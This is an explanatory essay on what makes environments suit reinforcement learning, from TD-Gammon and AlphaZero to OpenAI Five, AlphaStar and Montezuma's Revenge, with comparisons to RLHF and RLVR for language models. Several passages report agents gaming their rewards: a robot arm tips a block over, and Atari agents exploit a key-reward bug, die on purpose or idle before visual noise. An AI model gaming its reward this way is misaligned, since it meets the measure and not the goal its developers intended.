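# What makes an environment suit reinforcement learning, and how much of it holds for language models

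## What does reinforcement learning need from an environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after some of them, and adjusts itself to collect larger rewards in future. In supervised learning, a person or a data set supplies the correct response to each example and the program imitates it. A reinforcement learner receives only a measure of how well it did, so it has to try actions it currently seldom chooses in order to discover better ones.

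Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and several other games. The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use it too. Learning by trial and error is very different in games and in language, because a game ends with a winner and a computer can start another one at once, while an essay has no winner. How much of the success in games carries over to language depends on what reinforcement learning needs from its environment, and a very small game can show most of that.

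### The learning loop

Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses as X. The situation, or state, is the board when it is X's turn, and the action is the empty square X chooses. The opponent then places an O, which produces the next situation, and this repeats until someone has three in a row or the board is full. One complete game is an episode. Under the usual convention, which Plaat (2020) sets out in *Learning to Play*, a win gives a reward of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Every move that does not end the game also gives 0.

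The program's policy is the rule it uses to pick moves. For each board, the policy gives every empty square a probability. A beginner might give them all the same probability. Noughts and crosses has so few boards that a program can keep its policy in a table with one line per board. Go has far too many for that, so Go programs use a neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Changing the parameters to improve play on one board also changes play on similar boards, including boards the program has never encountered.

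The value function estimates how good each situation is: the reward the player can expect from there to the end of the game if it keeps to its policy. Only finished games have a known value, so the program has to work backwards from them. Temporal-difference learning is a simple way to do this. It starts every unfinished board at 0 and, after each turn, moves the earlier board's value a fraction of the way towards the later board's value. If the fraction is a tenth, the first time X wins from a certain board, that board's value goes from 0 to 0.1. The next time the same line of play comes up, the board one turn earlier goes from 0 to 0.01, and the board just before the win rises to 0.19. After many games, the table shows which early positions tend to lead to wins, even though no early move earned a reward itself.

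A player that always takes the move with the highest recorded value learns nothing about the other moves. The common remedy is to play a random move now and then, perhaps one time in ten.

### The decision process

The formal name for all this is a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner's aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in essentially this form:

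$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\,\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. T is the number of steps in the episode, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. With γ at 0.9, a win ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as a win now. Board games normally use a γ of 1, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

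Plaat notes that in chess and Go, a move leads with certainty to one new position. But the opponent replies before the player's next turn, so the player can't be certain which position they will face then. From the player's perspective, the opponent is in effect part of the transition probabilities, and a stronger opponent changes them even though the rules stay the same.

An environment is Markov if the next state depends only on the present state and action. Chess and Go break this condition slightly, because their repetition rules depend on earlier positions. A program can satisfy the condition by including the relevant history in the state. A language model that browses the web or runs code sees only part of the situation, such as one page or one error message. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore define its policy as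 acting on the whole record of what it has seen and done.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the five parts into two groups, the dynamics and the task. The dynamics are the states, actions and transitions, which describe where the learner is, what it can do and what happens when it does it. The task includes the reward, the starting situations, the discount and the point at which an episode ends. The same maze can be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The task can also stay the same while the dynamics change, as when a robot has to grasp the same cup with a different amount of friction. Luo and colleagues reserve the word "environment" for the dynamics, but they acknowledge that the standard literature often uses it for both groups together. The wider sense is more useful for comparing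 Go with language, because much of the difference is in the reward.

### How the policy improves

Many reinforcement learning programs, and nearly all language models trained with reinforcement learning, use a policy-gradient method. The program plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and compares each episode's reward with the batch average. If an episode did better than average, the program adjusts its parameters to make the actions in that episode somewhat more probable in the situations where they occurred. It makes them less probable if the episode did worse. The program then discards all or nearly all of the batch and plays a new one with the changed policy.

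If a program wins six games of noughts and crosses and loses four, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward is 0.2. Subtracting that average gives every move in a won game a weight of +0.8, which makes it more likely, and every move in a lost game a weight of −1.2, which makes it less likely. This is crude, because a blunder in a won game gets the same weight as the move that won it. The method works because good moves turn up in won games more often than blunders do, and over enough games that difference outweighs the noise. Lambert explains that subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy without changing their long-run direction. A learned value function can replace the average and give each move its own baseline. Many versions also limit the size of each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used one, stops adjusting an action's probability once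 it has moved by a set proportion in the desired direction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant for language models, draws several answers to the same question and compares each with the group. In the formula Li and colleagues give, the group's average reward is subtracted from each answer's reward, and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

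### Three stages of training a language model

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, learning to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). This is imitation, since the text supplies the right answer at every step. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", in Lambert's example, it might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It is still a strong starting policy for reinforcement learning because it already writes fluent prose and knows a good deal, whereas AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, began by moving at random.

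Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came into wide use with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first trained a pretrained model to imitate good responses, using roughly 10,000 examples of instructions paired with such responses. People then chose which they preferred from pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, which is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first leads by one point. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a policy-gradient method trained the language model to earn higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from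 its starting point, because the reward model's score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training method but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, though researchers had trained models on checked mathematics answers before then. An answer that passes the check earns a fixed reward (10 points in *Tulu 3*), and any other answer earns nothing. The report's roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers and instructions a short program could check the model had followed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where such checks exist: mathematics, computer code with tests to run, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games,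 whose results are the oldest automatic check in the field.

The balance of training has been shifting toward reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, used 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one training chip) for reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with a lot of reinforcement learning in one domain, and then use them to teach a single final model. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. Practice still varies a lot between developers.

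### Six properties of Go

A policy-gradient method will run in almost any environment that returns a numerical reward, but it won't necessarily learn much. Go suits such methods unusually well in six ways.

- Exact reward means a score that measures the real goal without error. The rules of Go decide the winner from the final board, and winning is the goal.
- Cheap episodes are attempts that a computer can run and score quickly, in great numbers and in parallel. A game of Go between two programs needs no physical board and no people, so a data centre can play thousands at once.
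- Free resets let the learner restart from any earlier situation at no cost. A Go position is a short list of stones plus a little history, which a program can save and reload whenever it likes.
- Reachable reward means that the starting policy earns some reward often enough to learn from it. Two players who move at random will still, in the end, fill the board, and one of them will have won.
- A matched opponent is an adversary whose strength rises with the learner's. In Go a copy of the learner can simply take the other colour, an arrangement known as self-play.
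- The training task is identical to the target task when the learner practises exactly what it will later have to do. A Go program trains on the same board and under the same rules as in a championship match.

*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) calls an environment resettable if its designers control the situation in which each episode begins, and reversible if the learner can return to an earlier situation during an episode. The two are easy to confuse, but a Go player cannot undo a move, while the programmer can start the next game from any position. Resets can be used, for example, to start the learner a step or two from the goal and then gradually move the starting point back.

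Reachable reward also needs care, because writers use the term "sparse reward" in two ways. Luo and colleagues apply it to any reward that comes rarely, and their example is a single win-or-loss signal at the end of a long episode, which would make Go sparse. Catacora Ocana and colleagues call a reward sparse if a policy that picks its actions evenly at random has practically no chance of meeting it. Every action then looks equally good, and the learner cannot tell how to improve. By that test, Go is not sparse when a random player faces another random player, because it wins about half its games. Against a professional, it would lose every game, its average reward would be −1, and no game would score above that average for the method to reinforce.

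## Why did strategy games become the testbed?

Researchers studied learning in board games long before any program could beat a champion. Arthur Samuel, who joined IBM in 1949, wrote a checkers program that recorded the positions it reached and whether each led to a win or a loss. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, Samuel coined the term "machine learning" for this process. In 1962, after thousands of games against itself, the program beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master. Self-play then fell out of favour. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, recall that such programs scaled badly and usually learned eccentric strategies that did poorly against experts.

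Interest returned with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, and grew with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017 and with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in 2019. All of these programs could learn from a clear win or loss. In the longest games, which also hide much of the map from the players, wins and losses came too rarely to learn from alone, so the designers added other training signals.

### Backgammon

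In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. A player who removes all their checkers before the opponent has removed any wins a "gammon", which counts double.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM first built Neurogammon, which learned by imitating recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then built TD-Gammon to test whether a similar neural network could learn as much from its own games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) attributes the appeal of board games for such a test to their exact reward and to episodes that take little compute to run.

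On each turn, the network estimates the expected result of every position the roll allows, and the program moves to the best one. Its training rule is the temporal-difference method, adapted from a table to a network:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here w is the network's parameters, Y_t is its estimate of the result at step t, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the change in the estimate after one more move. The gradient terms, ∇Y, give the direction to shift each parameter so that earlier estimates move the same way as that change. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. On the last move, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

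The network started with random parameters. Random players need hundreds or even thousands of moves to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60, but every game still ends with a result to learn from. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit enemy checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board, with no expert knowledge, played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and this stronger version played against human masters, so the famous results relied on some expert knowledge.

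TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, while version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro reported that the program surpassed the best human players when it looked a few moves ahead.

### Go, chess and shogi

Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for this kind of learning. A piece's value in those games depends heavily on the pieces around it, so the simple concepts that helped TD-Gammon early on would help less. Chess and Go also have no dice, so a program playing itself might keep playing much the same game, and Tesauro thought the designer would have to add some randomness.

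DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overcame both problems. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play instead. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

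AlphaZero applied a more general form of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no other knowledge of how to play. Its network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program runs a search. It plays out many imaginary continuations from the current position, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that it has tried less often. The number of times the search visited each move then becomes an improved set of move probabilities. Training reduces this quantity:

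$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the network's prediction, so the network learns to forecast who will win. The second term moves the network's move probabilities, p, towards the search's improved ones, π. The third keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. The network thus learns to imitate the choices it would make with the help of search, which gives it far more information per game than a win or loss alone would. During the search, the program must be able to reset the game to the same position again and again, and it must know exactly what each move will do. DeepMind added random noise to the move probabilities to encourage exploration, much as Tesauro had suggested.

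AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the leading shogi program, after less than two. These times are a little misleading because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at once, and four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play it. The program acts roughly 20,000 times in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step it chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, and it sees only the parts of the map near its own team.

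When so many actions precede the result, a win or loss is very weak evidence of whether any one of them was good. OpenAI therefore added rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources, and penalised character deaths. Its staff chose these signals once, at the start, from their own knowledge of the game. They also subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own, so that neither side could gain from something that helped both equally. Berner and colleagues found that the added signals were important for successful training. The signals made reward easier to obtain but a less exact measure of winning, since a team can collect a lot of gold and still lose.

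OpenAI simplified the task too. Hand-written rules decided what the characters bought and in what order, and controlled the courier that delivers items. The program supported 17 of the 117 characters and left out a few items that let a player control several units at once. The match against the world champions used the same restrictions, which narrowed the target task to match the training task.

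The game's publisher still changed the rules from time to time, and training from scratch after each change would have cost too much. OpenAI developed methods for carrying a trained network over to a new version of the game or of OpenAI's own code, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. One change of game version came eight days before the championship match.

OpenAI could generate Dota 2 episodes quickly only by running many games in parallel. It ran each training game at about half normal speed because this let the machines run more than twice as many at once. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a total of about 45,000 years of play, which at half speed works out to roughly 180,000 simultaneous games for the 180 days of training.

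StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army, again without seeing most of the map. Random actions almost never add up to a working economy and a sensible attack, so DeepMind first trained its program, AlphaStar, to imitate 971,000 recorded human games (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone made it better than 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind kept the network close to human play and gave it extra reward for building things in the same order as in a sampled human game.

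In StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so a program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind therefore built a league of opponents that included past versions of the program. The league also had "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main programs and did not need to play well in general.

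The table gives the main figures for each system. The figure of 1.5 million games comes from *TD-Gammon*, a page of teaching notes hosted by MIT, and the earlier figure of 300,000 comes from IBM.

| System | Reward | Typical game | Play used in training | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Who won, and whether by a gammon | 50–60 moves | 300,000 games at first, 1.5 million later | About a month for the first 300,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games to a former world champion |
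| AlphaGo Zero | Win or loss | About 150 moves | 4.9 million games | 3 days | Beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
| AlphaZero, in chess | Win, draw or loss | About 80 moves | 44 million games | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| OpenAI Five | Winning, plus hand-chosen rewards along the way | 45 minutes, about 20,000 steps | About 45,000 years | 180 days, spread over 10 months | Beat the world champions, 2–0 |
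| AlphaStar | Win, draw or loss, plus reward for following human strategies | Ten minutes or more, thousands of actions | Up to 200 years per program in an early version | 14 days for that version, 44 for the final one | Above 99.8% of ranked human players |

### What else games offered

Besides being learnable, games have a ready-made scale of human skill. Backgammon's online rating system put an average player at about 1,500 in the 1990s and a world-class player above 1,900, so researchers could use a program's rating to compare it with human players. The human standard can also be very high. Between 500,000 and a million people were playing Dota 2 at any one time in the years before OpenAI's match, and the prize fund for the 2019 world championship exceeded $35 million.

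A match against a champion is also a public event, and outsiders can understand its result more easily than most results in machine learning. Plaat recalls that when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, experts had thought a Go program of grandmaster strength was at least ten years away. Afterwards, AI researchers everywhere received invitations to explain what had happened, and many start-ups followed.

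Strategy games also usually leave no dispute about who won. Backgammon shows how useful this can be when a program's moves differ from the experts'. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which means moving a checker to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon chose a quieter move. To compare the two, analysts had the program play out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice rolls, and the quieter move came out ahead. This test relied on the program's own play, but a few top players then tried the move in tournaments and did well with it. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

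People can still dispute the conditions of a match. After beating the champions, OpenAI let the public play its program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins the human side had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began, but leaving them all out lowers the figure only to 99.0%. Chess players objected more strongly to the conditions of AlphaZero's first match with Stockfish, in which each program had a fixed minute per move and Stockfish had only a small memory for storing positions. DeepMind's later paper (2018) reported 1,000 games under conditions closer to a normal tournament, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

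Tesauro called games "a nice, convenient test domain" that presents "closed or trivial problems". He also warned in the 1995 article that other applications might lack the main convenience of games, which is that a computer can simulate everything. A program learning to trade shares, for instance, might have only a fixed amount of historical data. Researchers had picked games partly because learning was likely to work there, so success in games was weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

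### The dispute over backgammon

TD-Gammon's success was hard to repeat in other games, and researchers in the 1990s argued about how much of it was due to backgammon itself. Tesauro gave several reasons why the game might be unusually easy to learn. Simulated play is fast and practically unlimited. The dice force the program to explore by putting it in positions it would never have chosen, and they help bring even random games to an end. They also make the value of a position smooth, so a small change on the board usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, whereas in chess one misplaced piece can turn a win into a loss. Simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" already produce better play than a typical human beginner's, and the network can build on them.

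Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, of Brandeis University, took this line of thought much further in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996). They argued that the success had come from the game and the self-play arrangement, and that temporal-difference learning was "non-essential". They tested this by replacing the learning method with hill-climbing, about the simplest one available.

They took a network of almost the same design as one of Tesauro's and set all 3,980 of its parameters to zero. This was the first champion. To make a challenger, they added a little random noise to every parameter. The two then played a few games in pairs, using the same dice with the sides swapped, so that luck would partly cancel out. If the challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's parameters 5% of the way towards the challenger's, without working out which moves had been good. Later challengers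 had to win five out of six, and then seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences and released publicly. The best player Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. When they repeated the procedure ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. All ten were competitive after they changed the procedure to raise the standard for challengers only when challengers were succeeding often enough.

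Pollack and Blair's 1998 paper also tests how the choice of opponent affects learning. Champion and challenger now both played a fixed third network, a copy of the champion from round 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Learning was quick and then levelled off against the weakest of these networks, and was very slow at first against the strongest because the learner hardly ever won. Learning went better when the champion itself was the opponent than with any of the three fixed networks. Pollack and Blair attribute this to self-play keeping the chance of winning near 50%, where a game is most informative. This is direct evidence that a matched opponent helps learning, though each curve averages only four runs.

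Pollack and Blair also tried to measure what was special about backgammon. They took positions from games their best network played against itself and played each one out 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%. A player who blunders early can therefore still win, and can still learn from the rest of the game. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow. Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon's frequent reversals also stop a program from falling into a repetitive pattern in self-play, such as a long series of draws.

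In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) replied that the co-evolved player was much weaker than the original paper claimed. That paper had rated it close to his 1992 networks, which nobody had tested against Pubeval. Tesauro tested them over 10,000 games each. The network closest in design to the co-evolved player won 55.7%, and a larger one won 60.2%. The co-evolved player had won 40–45% of its games against Pubeval. Tesauro estimated that the gap between that and 56% was worth 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

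Tesauro also had a theory about why hill-climbing stopped where it did. Pubeval scores a position by adding up fixed values for its features, so it can't represent a point being useful early in the game and a burden later. A neural network that learns to represent this should beat Pubeval. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the best result was 41%. The network's parameters were still so small when progress stopped that it was in effect adding up fixed values too. He concluded that strong claims about why TD-Gammon had worked were "unwarranted".

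Tesauro was right about the level of play, and this matters because a method that leaves out the harder half of the game can't be used to show that the better method was unnecessary. Pollack and Blair had already softened their position by 1998, when they wrote that temporal-difference learning provided "some advantage" but was not essential. The criticism doesn't undermine the experiment with fixed opponents, since every version of it used the same hill-climbing. Their claim about the game's dynamics is less well supported. They wrote that hill-climbing would clearly fail on other problems of this size, but they didn't run it on one, and they measured reversals only in backgammon. To show that a property of backgammon explains the success, they would have needed to test a second game without that property.

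A later result also complicates Tesauro's theory if the theory is taken as a limit on evolutionary methods in general. *GP-Gammon* (2005) evolved backgammon programs by mutation and selection, and the best one won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. The comparison is loose, though, because it was a different kind of program from Pollack and Blair's network.

### Self-play backgammon in 2026

Most of the strongest backgammon programs since TD-Gammon have added something to self-play, such as expert features or a second stage of training on carefully analysed positions. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) tested how far self-play could get without such additions. The program receives only the raw board and the state of the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, and learns only from games against itself. Its network has about 563,000 parameters. For much of the training, Strehl also averaged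 over all 21 possible dice rolls when correcting an estimate, which removes a large source of noise.

Training took about 250 million games, or roughly 70 hours on one workstation. At its fastest, the workstation played nearly 4,000 games a second, enough to match TD-Gammon's first month of games in under 80 seconds.

The resulting program, PureTD, plays close to the level of the best programs without looking ahead. It beats GNU Backgammon, a standard open-source program, by 0.027 points per game even when its opponent looks one move ahead. In an independent analysis of its decisions, PureTD had an error rate of 0.80. Backgammon's top human title requires 2.5 or lower, and only two living players hold it. Strehl found that adding deliberate exploration helped little because the dice already provided enough variety, which supports one of the explanations from the 1990s.

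PureTD also helps with the old dispute. TD-Gammon already had the dice, the clear result and the evenly matched opponent in 1992, so these can't explain why PureTD is so much stronger. The network, the training method and the number of games changed. Strehl's smallest network, with a single hidden layer, lost to the main one by 0.158 points per game, although it was also trained less thoroughly. It seems that backgammon's properties let even a crude method learn, and that the quality of the learner determined how well it played.

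The developers of three other backgammon programs released in 2026 reported that self-play had stalled well below the level they wanted, and all three switched to training on GNU Backgammon's evaluations. Strehl's own models also seemed to have stopped improving, but another 500 million games made them better by 0.003 to 0.007 points per game. The other developers may have stopped too early or used less suitable networks, but nobody has compared the training runs closely enough to know. GNU Backgammon still beats PureTD if GNU Backgammon looks two moves ahead and PureTD doesn't look ahead, but GNU Backgammon then takes at least 69 times as long per decision.

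## Which properties have been shown to predict success?

Pollack and Blair could not show which property of backgammon made it learnable, because they studied only one game. Later researchers compared many environments. Some listed what known successes had in common, while others measured a property across a large set of environments and checked whether it predicted where programs learned. The second method gives much stronger evidence, but so far researchers have mostly applied it to one property, reachable reward.

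### Three checklists

Alex Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, drew up a checklist while working on robotics at Google. Most of the essay describes failures. One of the most efficient programs of the time needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level at the typical Atari video game, which most people pick up within minutes. On a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum, three runs out of ten failed, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. Irpan then looked at the successes and picked out five properties that make learning easier:

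- The program can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Someone has simplified the problem. OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played only the early part of a one-against-one game, with the same character on both sides.
- The program can play against itself.
- The reward is clean, learnable and hard to game.
- If the designers have to add intermediate rewards, these come often and soon after the actions that earn them.

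Irpan thought none of these properties was essential, and counted neural architecture search as a success even though each attempt required training a whole network.

The two items about reward can conflict. In one experiment Irpan describes, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block, and it learned to tip the block over. A reward for only the finished stack would have been exact, but the arm might never have received it.

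Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. He listed five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed three. An environment has to be resettable, so that the program can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one.

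| Property | Irpan | Wei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Clean and hard to game | Agreed truth, little noise | Automatic score |
| Cheap episodes | Almost unlimited experience | Fast checks, many at once | Many attempts |
| Free resets | – | – | New attempts only |
| Reachable reward | Learnable, or else frequent added rewards | Task is solvable, check can rank solutions | – |
| Matched opponent | Self-play | – | – |
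| Training task identical to target task | Partly, by simplifying the problem | Only for one-off research problems | – |

All three lists include some form of exact reward and episodes that take few resources to run. Karpathy's "resettable" requires only that an episode can be started afresh, while Go also allows a return to any earlier position.

The later lists drop self-play, probably because they were written with language models in mind, and a mathematics problem with an answer key has no opponent. Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that training on automatic checks had become a standard stage for language models by the end of 2025. His list also leaves out reachable reward, perhaps because pretraining already lets a model solve some of its training problems. Irpan had named this sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning as one of several hopeful directions.

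None of the lists came from a test of whether the properties predict success. Irpan worked backwards from past successes, and he called his selection of them subjective. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But as Wei also notes, hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few tasks that could prove the law wrong.

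### Montezuma's Revenge

Meeting all of Karpathy's conditions does not guarantee that a program will learn. Atari games meet them, since they have automatic scores, run quickly on a computer and restart at will. In 2015 DeepMind's program DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action from the picture on the screen, played many of these games well, but it scored no points on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames of training.

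The player guides an explorer through an underground temple full of traps. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the first room offers only two rewards, 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door with it. To reach the key, the explorer has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull, and most random sequences of moves end in death. The rest of the level is harder still. To finish it, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the player must collect at least three of the four keys, visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms, and save two of the keys until nearly the end.

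DQN had nothing to reinforce because every attempt scored zero. Very rare success is also a problem, even if the learner never misses a success. *Planning to Learn* (2026) demonstrates this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program must sort into categories. The experiment treated each label as an action and computed the policy gradient exactly, averaging over every possible label, so the result did not depend on luck or exploration. The network reached 4.2% accuracy, compared with 62% when trained with cross-entropy, the usual training method for imitation.

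If the network gives the right label with probability p, the policy gradient weights that photograph by p(1 − p) and cross-entropy weights it by 1 − p. With a thousand categories and an untrained network, p is about 0.001, so the policy gradient starts by giving the photograph roughly a thousandth of the weight that cross-entropy gives it. The comparison used the same learning rate for both methods, and a higher one for the policy gradient might have narrowed the gap, but the factor of 1/p between the weights follows from the formulas.

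Later programs made progress on Montezuma's Revenge with an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. DQN-CTS scored 3,705, and RND scored about 11,000, which is more than double an amateur's score and roughly enough to finish the first level.

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that used free resets instead. It kept a record of the places it had reached, restored the game to one of them and explored at random from there, so it didn't have to repeat the dangerous journey each time. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, or 666,474 when its designers gave it some knowledge of the game. *TopoExplore* (2026) lists that knowledge as the current level, the room, the keys held and the explorer's position. Go-Explore's best score was about 18 million, when the human record was 1.2 million. The comparison with earlier programs is a little unfair, because Go-Explore did part of its training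 in a version of the game without randomness.

At such high scores, even a video game's reward stopped being exact. The score rolls over at 1 million, and the standard Atari software counted this as a loss of a million points until *First return, then explore* (2020) fixed it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another bug, in which a player who touches a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so a program can repeat this forever, and the researchers had to write a detector to stop theirs from doing so.

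*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that explore by curiosity alone still score zero in the game. The paper's own method needed 20 million steps to make real progress, and RND needed 50 million.

### A catalogue of obstacles

Environments with rare rewards also differ in ways that can determine whether a program learns. Catacora Ocana and colleagues collected nine such features from the literature: resets, reversibility, the need to retrace one's steps, subtasks that can be done in any order, distractors, random outcomes, different actions with identical effects, deadly states, and layouts that change with every episode.

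Having to retrace its steps can stop a program that relies on a bonus for novelty, as happened to DQN-CTS in Montezuma's Revenge. The player must fetch a key and then walk back past the starting point to a door. The key is so small on the screen that the way back looks almost the same as the way there, where the program had already used up its bonus. When researchers allowed it only one life, it could not leave the first room. In the normal game, which gives the player six lives, it found about 15 rooms per run. It avoided the walk back by killing itself as soon as it had the key, after which the game returned it to the start with the key still in hand.

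A distractor is something that moves or changes but doesn't affect the task. When two research teams added random visual noise to Montezuma's Revenge, RND's score fell almost to zero. The noise always looked new, so the program could collect its novelty bonus by standing still.

Randomness in the controls can do similar harm. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested ICM, a program that seeks out whatever it predicts badly, in a maze of seven rooms with a jewel in the last one. ICM learned to collect the jewel in nearly every episode, but when each move had a 25% chance of repeating the previous one, it never found the jewel in 40,000 episodes and barely got out of the first room. Each version had only three runs, but the difference is very large.

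Deadly states can discourage exploration when a program earns a bonus for each moment it survives among unfamiliar things. The program may collect more by waiting just short of a dangerous jump than by attempting it, because dying would end the bonuses.

Resets and reversibility can remove the problem of rare rewards. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to fit a ring over a peg 15 centimetres tall and earned a reward only when it finished. A standard policy-gradient method failed on its own, but it learned the task when the researchers started the ring almost in place and gradually moved the starting point away. The program found new starting points by moving outwards from the goal. This would fail in a task where moves can't be reversed, such as one whose goal lies at the bottom of a cliff that the robot can't climb.

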